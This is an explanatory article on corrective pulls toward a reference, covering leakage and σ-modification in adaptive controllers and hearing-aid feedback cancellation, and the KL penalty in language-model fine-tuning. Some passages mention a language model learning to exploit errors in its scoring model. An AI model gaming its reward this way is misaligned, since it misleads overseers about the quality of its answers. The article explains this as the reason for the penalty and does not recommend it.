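# Corrective pulls toward a reference and their cost to task performance

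## What is a corrective pull toward a reference, and what can it cost?

A corrective pull is a term in a system's update or operation that moves the system toward a reference, more strongly the further away the system is. The reference may be a stored setting, an earlier version of the system, or a normal range of internal activity. Engineers add such terms to machines that adjust their own settings, because noise can slowly move those settings away from useful values. Developers of AI language models add comparable terms when they retrain a model or alter its workings while it runs. The pull acts the same way whatever moved the system from the reference, so it opposes changes that the task requires as well as changes caused by noise, which can reduce task performance.

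### A hearing aid and a language model

A hearing aid whistles when sound from its loudspeaker leaks back into its microphone and the device amplifies it repeatedly. Many aids suppress the whistle by imitating the leak with a small filter and subtracting the filter's output from the microphone signal. The leak changes when the wearer stands near a wall or holds a phone to the ear, so a fixed filter is not enough. Moore (2026) reports in *Hearing Aids*, a review of current devices, that most modern aids pair a fixed filter, based on a measurement made during fitting, with an adaptive one that follows later changes. These systems still produce artifacts, sometimes by cancelling a steady musical tone.

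That fault comes from the adaptation itself. A sustained flute note looks much like a whistle, and the filter's coefficients (the numbers that define it) can grow to values that have little to do with the leak. Kates and Melanson (2002), in *Feedback cancellation apparatus and methods utilizing adaptive reference filter mechanisms*, a US patent, proposed a remedy: store the coefficients found in the dispenser's office, and let the current ones decay back toward them. If $w_k(m)$ is coefficient $k$ during block $m$ of sound, and $w_k(0)$ is its stored value, the update is

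$$w_k(m+1) = w_k(m) - 2\mu\beta\,[w_k(m) - w_k(0)] + 2\mu \sum_n e_n(m)\, g_{n-k}(m).$$

The last term is the learning term. It correlates the sound left after subtraction, $e$, with the signal entering the filter, $g$, and shifts the coefficient in the direction that would reduce $e$. The step size is set by $\mu$. The middle term is the corrective pull, with a weight set by $\beta$. Suppose $2\mu\beta$ is 0.01. The pull then lowers a coefficient that is 0.5 above its stored value by 0.005 in the next block, and one that is 0.1 above by only 0.001. If the learning term were zero, the gap would halve in about 69 blocks.

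Kates and Melanson also describe a clamp, which limits the coefficients' combined distance from the stored values. Within that limit, the clamp does not pull the coefficients toward those values.

The AI case looks different on the surface. A language model continues a text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. To make the answers more useful, a developer can let the model write responses, score them with a second model trained on human preferences, and adjust the first model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The scoring model makes mistakes, however, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training on the score alone may teach the language model to exploit them. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from an earlier copy of the model, the reference policy. "Policy" is the general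 term for a rule that selects actions, and here the actions are responses. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) writes the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

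Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

Programs often compute the penalty token by token. If the model in training gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference policy gave it 0.1, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39, so with a $\beta$ of 0.1 the penalty for that token is 0.14. If the probability had risen only to 0.2, the penalty would have been 0.07. A token that has become less likely gets a small negative penalty, but the average over the model's own responses is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, the penalty falls mainly on responses that were improbable under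 the reference policy and that training has made common.

### The parts of an adaptive controller

The hearing aid's filter is a controller that tunes itself while it works. Researchers in adaptive control theory have studied such controllers for decades. In *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) mention robot arms whose dynamics depend on the load, and a wiring machine whose spool changes in inertia. A controller with fixed settings may perform well at one load or inertia and badly at another.

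Control engineers call the physical process under control the plant. A heated room will do as an example. Let $y$ be the deviation of its temperature from the thermostat setting, in degrees, and suppose that nine tenths of any deviation remains a minute later if the heating does nothing about it. With a heating adjustment $u$, the room obeys

$$y(t+1) = 0.9\,y(t) + u(t).$$

The occupant wants the deviation to halve every minute. The target behaviour, meaning the output that the controller should produce, is therefore $y(t+1) = 0.5\,y(t)$. The controller applies $u(t) = -\hat r\,y(t)$, with adjustable parameter $\hat r$. Setting $\hat r$ to 0.4 would give exactly the target behaviour, but the designer cannot work out this value in advance because they do not know the figure of 0.9.

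Suppose the controller starts with $\hat r = 0.1$. A deviation of one degree then shrinks to 0.8 degrees instead of the target of 0.5, and the difference of 0.3 is the error. The adaptation law is the rule that turns errors into changes of the parameter. A simple one multiplies the error by the deviation that led to it and by a step size, then adds the result to $\hat r$. With a step size of 0.5, $\hat r$ moves from 0.1 to 0.25 after the first minute and to about 0.30 after the second. The algebra comes from a one-parameter example in Landau and colleagues, and the numbers are illustrative.

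An inner loop corrects the room's temperature, and an outer loop corrects the controller. Each has its own error. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) distinguish the output error, which a sensor can measure, from the parameter error, which nobody can measure because the right value is unknown. The output error can be small while the parameter is still wrong. For instance, if the temperature hardly ever deviates, almost any $\hat r$ will look satisfactory. The cost of a pull may therefore appear in only one of the two errors.

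### Target behaviour, reference value and reference policy

Now suppose the manufacturer stores a factory value of 0.2 for $\hat r$ and adds a term to the adaptation law that pulls $\hat r$ back toward it. Control engineers call this term leakage. The factory value is the reference value, the parameter setting that the term pulls toward. In many control texts, the reference value is zero.

The literature calls both the target behaviour and the reference value a "reference", so they are easy to confuse. The target behaviour is a course of temperatures over time, and departures from it drive the learning. The pull comes from departures from the reference value, which is a number stored inside the controller. The learning and the pull would agree only if the factory happened to choose 0.4 as the reference value.

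Machine learning adds to the confusion by using the term "reference model" differently from control engineering. For Landau and colleagues, as for most control engineers, a reference model describes the desired output, so it is a target behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term for the copy of a language model from which the penalty measures distance, which is a reference policy. A control engineer will therefore read "close to its reference model" as evidence of success, while to a machine-learning researcher it may only mean that training has changed little.

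The reference can also change over time. In language-model training, it is usually a copy of the model as it stood after learning to follow instructions, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a later checkpoint can replace it. Kates and Melanson likewise let the hearing aid's stored coefficients change, slowly or intermittently, when the incoming sound covers a broad enough range of frequencies to give a reliable estimate of the leak.

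Adaptive control and machine learning share methods as well as vocabulary. Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, trace model-based adaptive control and an early form of machine learning to two publications that appeared close together around 1960. Both used gradient descent, one to tune a controller and the other to train a pattern classifier. Gradient descent changes each parameter by small steps in the direction that reduces the error. The classifier's training method, later known as least mean squares, is also used to adjust the filter in the patented hearing aid. Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, point out that one corrective pull, leakage toward zero, has the same form as ℓ2 regularisation, a standard machine learning technique that adds the squared size of the parameters to the quantity that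 training minimises.

The match is in the update rule, and the settings where the rule is used can still differ. Gibson and Acharya stress that in adaptive control the next data depend on the controller's current parameters, while in ordinary online regression they do not. For example, a wrong setting in the room heater changes the temperatures from which the heater will learn.

### Where a pull can act in a language model

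A language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations. Three sets of numbers in it matter here. The weights are the adjustable parameters of the calculations, which training sets and which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the intermediate results for a particular text, so they differ with every prompt and every token. The output probabilities are the final results, one for each token that might come next.

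Fine-tuning changes the weights of a model that has already learned from a large body of text by training it further, usually on a narrower set of examples or toward a more specific goal. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples contain the answers that the model should give. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own responses, each response receives a reward, and training changes the weights to make well-rewarded responses more probable. Because the model learns from its own responses, its current weights help determine what it learns from next.

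A pull on the weights most closely resembles leakage. During fine-tuning, a developer can penalise the distance between each weight and its earlier value, which serves as the reference. The penalty is easy to compute, but the distance between weights doesn't reliably show how much behaviour has changed. Swapping two internal units, together with all their connections, can change the weights a lot without changing any output, while a small change to a few influential weights can alter many outputs.

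The KL penalty pulls the model's output probabilities toward those of the reference policy, and the weights can take any values that keep those probabilities close. It is computed only on the training prompts and the responses the model tends to give to them, so behaviour on quite different prompts may shift without adding to the penalty. Because the penalty changes the weights during training, its effect persists after training stops.

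Activation steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs, along a chosen direction, for example one that researchers have associated with a particular trait or tone. The weights stay the same, so turning steering off returns the model to its original state. Some steering adds the same amount at every token, regardless of the distance from any reference, so it fits the definition of a corrective pull only loosely. Activation capping fits better because it acts only when activity along the direction leaves a set range. Reminders fit even more loosely than constant steering. A reminder is a sentence that repeats the original goal to an agent (a language model that carries out a long task in many steps), and it changes only the text that the model reads.

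### What a pull can cost, and what it protects against

The most direct harm to performance is a steady-state offset, an error that remains after the system has settled. In the heated room, the adaptation law pushes $\hat r$ toward 0.4 and the pull draws it toward 0.2. As long as people keep opening the door, which creates deviations to learn from, the parameter will tend to settle between the two, and the room will recover from each disturbance more slowly than the occupant wanted. More time does not help, because the two forces are in balance. A language model under a KL penalty may similarly settle at a lower reward than it could have reached. This is a loss only to the extent that the missing reward reflected better answers rather than the scoring model's errors.

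A pull can also slow adaptation. When the system starts at the reference value, the pull shortens each step toward a better setting, so the system takes longer to come within a given distance of that setting, if it gets there at all. The pull also speeds up any return to the reference. The delay matters most where conditions change often and the new conditions are far from those under which the reference was chosen.

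The pull can also cause oscillation. Once the error is small, little opposes the pull, and it may undo what the system has learned. Performance then worsens, the larger error drives new learning, and the cycle can repeat. This is harder to manage than a constant offset, which a designer can measure and allow for, because an oscillating system may pass a test while its error is small and fail later.

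A corrective pull has these costs, but it also protects against parameter drift, the slow movement of adapted parameters caused by noise or disturbance rather than by information about the task. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe an adaptive controller as a kind of integrator, meaning it adds up its corrections over time. Disturbances enter the sum too. Drift may go unnoticed while the output still looks right, and it can end in bursting, a short episode of large error after a long period of good performance.

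When a language model exploits an error in the scoring model, the error can reward the same bad response every time and, unlike random noise, push the language model steadily in one direction. A corrective pull resists both kinds of movement, but a pull strong enough to counter noise may be too weak to counter a steady push.

How strong a correction should be therefore depends partly on how far the right setting is likely to be from the reference. Kates and Melanson were able to measure this. Holding a telephone handset near the aided ear changed the response of the leak by about 10 decibels, whatever type of earmould the wearer used. For the clamp version of their device, they wanted the tightest limit that still allowed such a change, so they let the coefficients differ from the stored ones by up to about twice the combined size of the stored ones.

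## Why do adaptive systems drift and burst when nothing holds them?

Without a corrective pull, small disturbances can accumulate in an adaptive controller's parameters until it fails, although the plant has not changed.

### An estimate that can only rise

Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, a set of graduate lecture notes, show the problem in a plant with a single output $y$, which the controller should hold at zero:

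$$\dot y = \theta y + u + d.$$

Here $\dot y$ is the rate at which $y$ changes, $u$ is the control input and $d$ is a disturbance that nobody measures. The unknown constant $\theta$ describes the plant's own behaviour. If it is positive, a deviation left alone grows. The controller and its adaptation law are

$$u = -cy - \hat\theta y - qy^3, \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = \Gamma y^2.$$

The term $-cy$ is fixed feedback. The term $-\hat\theta y$ should cancel the plant's own $\theta y$, where $\hat\theta$ is the current estimate of $\theta$. The cubic term adds force against large deviations, and $\Gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation.

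Without a disturbance, the deviation $y$ dies out and the estimate $\hat\theta$ stays within bounds. The proof combines the squared deviation and the squared parameter error in $V = \tfrac12 y^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\Gamma}(\hat\theta-\theta)^2$. The terms that contain the parameter error cancel in the rate of change of $V$, which leaves $-cy^2 - qy^4$, so $V$ falls whenever $y$ differs from zero.

Karafyllis and Krstic simulate the case $\theta = 3$, $c = 1$, $\Gamma = 10$ and $q = 0.5$, starting from $y = 0.5$ and $\hat\theta = 0$. The feedback is too weak at first. Solving the equations for these values shows $y$ rising to about 0.75 and then falling to zero, while $\hat\theta$ climbs and levels off at about 4.19, above the true value of 3. Adaptation stops once the deviation is gone, whether or not the estimate is correct.

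Adding the disturbance $d = 2\sin(\pi t)$, a steady vibration that averages to zero, makes the estimate $\hat\theta$ rise without bound. The estimate can never fall, because $y^2$ is never negative. It cannot level off either, because the integral of $y^2$ over all time would then be finite and $y$ would have to die away, but the vibration keeps moving $y$. Karafyllis and Krstic point out that their argument guarantees a bounded estimate only if the disturbance has finite energy (a finite integral of $d^2$), which is true of a single knock but not of a vibration that never stops.

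$\hat\theta$ rises more slowly as time passes. A rough calculation, which averages over each cycle of the vibration and ignores the small cubic term, puts it near 12 at time 20, near 20 at time 100 and near 41 at time 1,000. A larger $\hat\theta$ means stronger feedback, so the swings in $y$ shrink over the same period, from about 0.19 to 0.11 and then to 0.05. The controller would therefore seem to be improving to anyone who watched only the output.

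That conclusion would be correct in the equations, but physical equipment responds with some delay, and strong feedback that acts late pushes the output the wrong way. If the control input in this example took effect 0.05 time units late, the loop would become unstable once $\hat\theta$ passed about 28.5. The drift would bring $\hat\theta$ to that value in roughly 300 time units, and the adaptation law cannot lower it again.

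Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, made this type of failure famous. They simulated a published algorithm, designed for a plant with one slow response, on a plant that also had a faster, well-damped response. The command was a constant 2.0, and they added a vibration of size 0.5 to the output. The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but one feedback parameter was drifting, and it drifted until the system went unstable. The same happened with a constant disturbance, and with a vibration of only 0.1 when the fast response was less well damped.

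A smaller disturbance delays the failure without preventing it. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving the disturbance makes the system last four times as long. The disturbance is squared because it enters the adaptation law twice, once through the error and once through the signal that multiplies the error. This square has a positive average even when the disturbance is a vibration that averages to zero.

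Early versions of the paper had caused lively arguments at conferences since 1980 because it concluded that engineers could not rely on the adaptive algorithms then in the literature. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described the slow instability as a new phenomenon that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) listed the counterexample among the failures that theorists had since learned to explain.

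### Persistent excitation

The control theorist Karl Johan Åström gave part of that explanation in a commentary published alongside the original paper by Rohrs and colleagues. He argued that the trouble arose because the controller was adjusting two parameters, while a constant command supplies only enough information to determine one. The parameters could therefore settle anywhere along a curve of equally good values, and disturbances could move them along it.

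Control theorists call the missing condition persistent excitation. Let $\phi(t)$ be the list of measured signals that multiply the unknown parameters. In the definition that Annaswamy and Fradkov give, $\phi$ is persistently exciting if there are a window length $T > 0$ and a level $\alpha > 0$ such that

$$\int_t^{t+T} \phi(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)^{\mathsf T}\,d\tau \;\ge\; \alpha I \qquad \text{for all } t \ge t_0,$$

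where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inequality is easier to read one direction at a time. Pick any combination of the parameters, represented by a vector $v$ of length one. The condition requires the integral of $(v^{\mathsf T}\phi)^2$ over every window to be at least $\alpha$. At any instant, the signals carry information about just one combination of parameters. Over a window they must cover every combination, and they must go on doing so indefinitely.

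In the scalar plant, $\phi$ is $y$. A controller that drives $y$ to zero also drives the integral to zero, which is why the undisturbed estimate could stop at 4.19. Successful control therefore removes the information used for learning. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) describes the same difficulty in flexible structures, where little excitation may remain for the adaptation law once the controller has suppressed the vibration, and the parameters can then drift.

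Designers can seldom require persistent excitation, because the machine's users choose the commands. Ordinary tracking does not require it either, which Annaswamy and Fradkov consider a strength, since a machine has to behave safely before it has finished learning. Without persistent excitation, however, different parameter values can fit the data equally well.

Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. Their plant has two unknown parameters, $a$ and $b$, and obeys

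$$y_{k+1} = -a\,y_k + b\,u_k.$$

The input $u$ steps up to 1 and stays there. After a short transient the output is constant, and setting $y_{k+1} = y_k$ gives $y = b/(1+a)$. The true values are $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.7$, so the output settles at about 0.41. Every other pair with the same ratio $b/(1+a)$ predicts the same constant output, for example $a = 0$ with $b = 0.41$, or $a = -0.5$ with $b = 0.21$. These pairs form a straight line on a graph of $b$ against $a$.

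In their simulation with measurement noise, the estimate moved quickly to this line and then wandered along it. Each update shifts the estimates in the direction of the current signals, $(u, -y)$ for the pair $(b, a)$. Once the output has settled, that direction is at right angles to the line, so updates correct errors that take the estimate off the line. Noise tilts the direction slightly, which adds a small step along the line to each update. No later error corrects this step, because the new position fits the data as well as the old one, so the adaptation law just adds these steps up. According to Landau and colleagues, for such a sum to drift, the product of the disturbance and the measured signals, weighted by the adaptation gain, must have a nonzero average.

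A drifted estimate is harmless until the input changes. Suppose the estimates have drifted to $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.21$ when the input jumps from 1 to 2. The model predicts an output of 0.62 at the next step, but the plant produces 1.11. Both then settle at 0.82, so the model predicts the steady states correctly but is badly wrong about the transition between them.

More variety in the input helps, but the input may still not determine every parameter. Hovd and Bitmead note that an input made of $m$ sine waves of different frequencies can determine $2m$ parameters. In a second simulation, they gave a controller five unknown parameters and a command made of two sine waves, which is enough to determine only four. The estimates drifted over two million samples, while tracking remained good after the initial transient.

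An engineer could add test signals to the command so that the data always constrain the parameters. However, these signals disturb the plant, and they have to be strong enough. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that, for a class of adaptive systems, all signals stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. Åström's alternative was to monitor the excitation and switch adaptation off when excitation is poor, following what he called the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

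### From quiet tracking to a burst

Drift may end in permanent instability, as in the simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, or in bursting, where the system recovers and the trouble later returns. Brian Anderson set out the mechanism in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). Annaswamy and Fradkov retell it with a plant that obeys $y_{k+1} = a\,y_k + b\,u_k$ and a constant target output of 1. The controller has two adjustable parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and applies $u_k = -\theta_1 y_k + \theta_2$. Substituting this into the plant gives

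$$y_{k+1} = g\,y_k + h, \qquad g = a - b\,\theta_1, \qquad h = b\,\theta_2.$$

Each step multiplies a deviation from the steady output by the closed-loop coefficient $g$, so the deviation shrinks toward zero if $g$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and grows if $g$ lies outside that range.

The cycle begins with quiet tracking. The output equals the target whenever $g + h = 1$, and many pairs of parameters satisfy that equation. If $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, for example, any pair with $\theta_2 = \theta_1 + 0.5$ holds the output at 1. The best pair is $\theta_1 = 0.5$ and $\theta_2 = 1$, which makes $g$ zero and removes a deviation in a single step. The pair 1.4 and 1.9 looks identical when nothing disturbs the system, but it gives $g = -0.9$, so a deviation changes sign and loses only a tenth of its size at every step.

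Disturbances then move the parameters along this line, as in Hovd and Bitmead's example. The constant output gives information only about the difference between $\theta_2$ and $\theta_1$. As $\theta_1$ drifts upward, $g$ falls, and the system takes longer to recover from each small disturbance.

When $\theta_1$ reaches 1.5, $g$ reaches $-1$ and the loop loses stability. At $\theta_1 = 1.6$, $g$ is $-1.1$, so the output swings above and below its target, further each time. If the parameters stayed there, a deviation of 0.01, too small to notice, would grow to about 0.11 after 25 steps and 1.2 after 50.

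The oscillation makes the output vary while the target stays constant, so the effect of $\theta_1$ can now be separated from that of $\theta_2$ in the data. The error is also large, so the adaptation law makes large corrections, which bring $g$ back into the stable range. Once the output settles, the excitation disappears. The parameters then stop at new constant values, which may not be the correct ones, and the next drift begins from there.

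Hovd and Bitmead describe a different trigger for the same cycle. Many controllers calculate the input by dividing by an estimate of how strongly it affects the plant. In Hovd and Bitmead's example, the line of equally good parameters passes through $a = -1$ and $b = 0$, where the input has no effect in the model. Near that point, the controller divides by a number close to zero and makes violent moves. These moves also produce informative data, which brings the estimates back to more reasonable values.

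It is hard to plan for when bursts will happen. Espana and Praly (1993) discuss them in connection with systems whose behavior depends sensitively on their starting conditions, a feature of chaos. Bursts are also easy to miss in an average. An error of 5 in one step out of 10,000, and no error in the rest, gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.05.

### How large a burst can a small disturbance cause?

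One might hope that tiny disturbances cause only tiny bursts. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that for a wide class of algorithms they need not. The class includes any algorithm that finds the true parameters when the data are free of noise and persistently exciting, changes its estimates at a limited speed, and keeps them inside a known set $M$ of allowed values. The plant is $y = w^{\mathsf T}\theta_* + d$, where $w$ is the list of input signals and $\theta_*$ holds the true parameters. For any limit $\delta$ on the disturbance, however small, there are inputs and disturbances for which the prediction error keeps returning to a peak of

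$$\max|w| \cdot \max_{\theta \in M} |\theta - \theta_*| \; + \; \delta.$$

As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the first part remains. It depends on the largest input and on how far the allowed set extends from the truth.

The proof constructs the burst in two phases. Let $\theta_0$ be the allowed value furthest from $\theta_*$. In the first phase, the input is varied but very weak, and the disturbance equals $w^{\mathsf T}(\theta_0 - \theta_*)$, which is within the limit because $w$ is so small. Adding this disturbance to the plant's equation gives $y = w^{\mathsf T}\theta_0$. The measurements are then exactly what a noise-free plant with parameters $\theta_0$ would have produced, so an algorithm that learns correctly from noise-free data must converge to $\theta_0$. In the second phase, the input rises to full strength in the direction where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_*$ differ, which turns the large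 parameter error into a large output error. The two phases can repeat without end.

Suppose there is one parameter, with a true value of 1 and an allowed range of $-4$ to 4, so the furthest allowed value is 5 away from the true one. With disturbances up to 0.01, an input of 0.002 is weak enough to hide this difference, and when the input later rises to 1, the error is about 5. If the disturbances are ten times smaller, the input in the first phase must be ten times weaker and the wait is usually longer, but the burst is still about 5.

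This is a worst case because the disturbance has to mirror the input exactly, which random sensor noise would hardly ever do for long. Feedback inside a real plant can do it more easily, since an effect the designer left out of the model may well be proportional to the output. Tsakalis simulated such a case. The plant needed a feedback parameter of $-1$, and a disturbance that never exceeded 0.5 acted like additional feedback of strength $-5$ as long as the output was small. Under a weak command, the controller's parameter drifted toward 4, because $4 - 5$ gives the required $-1$. After 85 time units, the disturbance vanished and the command rose to 1. The controller was now feeding the output back with the wrong sign, and a large burst followed. Later cycles also produced bursts.

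Slow changes in the plant can do the same damage without any disturbance. While the input is zero, the true parameters may move from one end of the allowed set to the other without affecting the data. The error appears when the input returns, and its worst-case size grows with the width of the set.

Tsakalis concludes from the proof that an algorithm that rules out such bursts must break at least one of the assumptions. Narrowing the set of allowed parameter values makes the bursts smaller. One remedy Tsakalis tests narrows the set while the system runs by discarding values inconsistent with the measurements, but it needs a known limit on the disturbance. A corrective pull breaks the assumption that the algorithm finds the true parameters from clean, varied data, because the pull makes the estimate settle between the true value and the reference value.

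## How much steady performance does a constant pull give up?

The best-known corrective pull in adaptive control adds one term to the adaptation law to stop parameter drift. The term acts even when there is no drift, so the system may settle with an error it would otherwise have removed.

### The σ-modification

In a technical report from the University of Illinois, Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control*, studied plants that have a fast response which the designer has ignored, the situation that Rohrs and colleagues made famous. They changed the adaptation law for a feedback gain $K$ to

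$$\dot K = \gamma\, e\, y - \sigma K.$$

The first term is ordinary learning at speed $\gamma$, driven by the output $y$ and its error $e$ relative to the target behaviour. The second term makes $K$ decay toward zero at rate $\sigma$, which gives the σ-modification its name. Riedle, Cyr and Kokotovic (1984), in *Disturbance instabilities in an adaptive system*, credit the idea to Petros Ioannou. They found that it counteracts the drift caused by a constant disturbance that switches from time to time.

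In Ioannou and Kokotovic's simulations, the pull kept the output error bounded in some runs but not in others. In one case, the ignored response had a time constant of 0.05 and the command was a sine wave of size 3 and frequency 10. The error grew without limit for $\sigma$ equal to 0, 0.02 and 0.06, but stayed bounded for 0.08. With a slower command, no value of $\sigma$ kept the error bounded when the time constant was 0.08, or when the initial error was 2.5 instead of 1.

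They also stated that if the plant has no ignored fast dynamics, a positive $\sigma$ leaves an output error of order $\sqrt\sigma$, whereas the unmodified law would have brought the error to zero. They called this a trade-off and wrote that the size of $\sigma$ "reflects our ignorance" of the fast dynamics. They advised setting $\sigma$ equal to an upper bound on the ignored time constant, if the designer has one.

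Engineers still accept this trade. *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) adds the same term to a controller with learned weights, and describes it as a restoring force that makes the bound on the remaining error nonzero. One reason the term is still used is that the designer doesn't need to know a bound on the parameter. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, compare the usual repairs to the adaptation law and find that only the σ-modification has this advantage. Projection, which keeps the estimate inside a chosen range, requires such a bound. A dead zone, which halts adaptation while errors are small, guarantees robustness only for limited disturbances and starting errors.

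### Why the estimate stays bounded

The scalar plant $\dot y = \theta y + u + d$, in which a steady vibration made the estimate $\hat\theta$ rise for ever, shows how the repair works. Karafyllis and Krstic's lecture notes keep the control input $u = -cy - \hat\theta y - qy^3$ and change only the adaptation law:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = \Gamma y^2 - \sigma\hat\theta.$$

The estimate can now fall. To prove that it stays bounded, Karafyllis and Krstic use the same combination $V$ of squared output and squared parameter error as before. Without the pull, a disturbance can push $V$ up however far the estimate has already gone, and no term brings it back. The pull contributes $-\frac{\sigma}{\Gamma}(\hat\theta-\theta)\hat\theta$. Far from the true value this is negative and grows with the square of the distance, so it eventually exceeds anything a bounded disturbance can add. The result is

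$$\dot V \le -\min(c,\sigma)\,V + \frac{\sigma\theta^2}{2\Gamma} + \frac{d^2}{2c}.$$

$V$ behaves like water in a leaking tank. The outflow is proportional to the level and the inflow is limited, so the level cannot stay above the maximum inflow divided by the leak rate. With the earlier values $\theta = 3$, $c = 1$, $\Gamma = 10$ and $q = 0.5$, along with $\sigma = 0.5$ and the vibration $d = 2\sin(\pi t)$, the inflow is at most 2.225. $V$ therefore ends up no higher than 4.45, which keeps $\hat\theta$ below about 12.4.

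This guarantee is conservative. The rough averaging that gave about 41 for the drifting estimate at time 1,000 gives about 3.4 for the leaking estimate, which then stays near that value.

One part of the inflow, $\sigma\theta^2/2\Gamma$, comes from the pull rather than the disturbance, and it is larger when the true parameter is further from zero. A term like this could be an artefact of a loose proof, so Karafyllis and Krstic also worked out where the system comes to rest.

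### The error that remains

Suppose there is no disturbance at all. At rest, both $y$ and $\hat\theta$ have stopped changing. If $y$ is not zero, the plant's equation then requires $\hat\theta = \theta - c - qy^2$, and the adaptation law requires $\Gamma y^2 = \sigma\hat\theta$. Combining them gives, for $\theta > c$,

$$y = \pm\sqrt{\frac{\sigma(\theta - c)}{\Gamma + \sigma q}}.$$

With the values above, $y$ settles at about 0.31 and $\hat\theta$ at about 1.95. The unmodified law would have brought $y$ to zero.

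The offset persists because only the error pushes the estimate up. Fixed feedback of strength $c = 1$ cannot stabilize a plant with $\theta = 3$ alone, so the controller needs an estimate of about 2. At that level the pull removes 0.98 from the estimate per unit of time, and learning has to add the same amount back, which requires a $y^2$ of 0.098. If the output reached zero, learning would stop and the estimate would decay until the feedback became too weak. The slightest deviation would then grow until learning balanced the pull again.

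If $\theta$ is smaller than $c$, the fixed feedback is enough. The estimate and the output both decay to zero, and the pull does not reduce performance once the system has settled.

A weaker pull leaves a smaller error, but the error shrinks slowly because of the square root. The table gives the offset for several values of $\sigma$, along with rough averages for the same plant under the vibration.

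| $\sigma$ | Settled error without disturbance | $\hat\theta$ under vibration | Size of the swings in $y$ under vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 8.2 | 0.29 |
| 0.005 | 0.032 | 17 | 0.13 |
| 0.002 | 0.020 | 23 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | rises without limit | shrinks toward zero |

The last column shows that the pull also weakens the feedback that suppresses the vibration, because it holds the estimate down. Every row is worse than no pull if judged by the output alone. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) reports similar behavior in a larger plant with three states and four estimated parameters. Without the σ-modification, the controller regulates the output very well even under a persistent disturbance, but the estimates grow without bound.

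The pull is useful because it limits $\hat\theta$, and the scalar plant with delayed control stays stable only while the estimate is below about 28.5. By the averages in the table, a $\sigma$ of 0.002 would be enough to keep it there, with an error of 0.02 in calm conditions. A designer who trusted only the inequality for $V$ would need a $\sigma$ of about 0.06, which would raise that error to 0.11. Most of the 0.11 would therefore come from caution about a disturbance that the designer cannot predict. Both error figures ignore the delay's small effect on $y$.

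The designer also can't calculate the offset in advance, because it depends on the unknown $\theta$. Karafyllis and Krstic consider it the method's main weakness that the designer can't control the settled error even when nothing disturbs the plant. Knowing an upper limit on $\theta$ would cap the offset, but it would also make projection possible, and the σ-modification would lose much of its advantage. Making $\sigma$ very small is not always safe either, since *On tuning leakage for performance-robust adaptive control* (1989) found that leakage constants poorly matched to the plant can allow bursting.

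### Moving the reference value

So far the pull has drawn the estimate toward zero, which says nothing about the plant. The same algebra works for any reference value $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Replacing $-\sigma\hat\theta$ with $-\sigma(\hat\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and solving for the resting point again gives

$$y^2 = \frac{\sigma(\theta - c - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\Gamma + \sigma q}$$

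as long as the right-hand side is positive. With $\sigma$ back at 0.5, a reference value of 1.5 halves the offset, from 0.31 to about 0.16. At a reference value of 2 the offset vanishes. A guess on the wrong side of zero makes matters worse: at $-2$ the offset is 0.44.

A constant pull gives up no steady performance if the controller can already do its task with the parameter at the reference value, because the pull and the task then no longer conflict once the output has settled. The reference value does not have to be correct. The true parameter is 3, but a reference of 2 is enough because the fixed feedback supplies the rest.

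A reference value of exactly 2 is a poor design, though. The output still goes to zero, but ever more slowly, because the feedback barely balances the plant's own growth. The remaining deviation is about 0.016 after 100 time units. With a reference value of 3, small deviations shrink by a factor of about 2.7 in every time unit. The reference value can also be too high. In the plant with delayed control, a value above 28.5 would hold the estimate in the unstable range that the pull was supposed to keep it out of.

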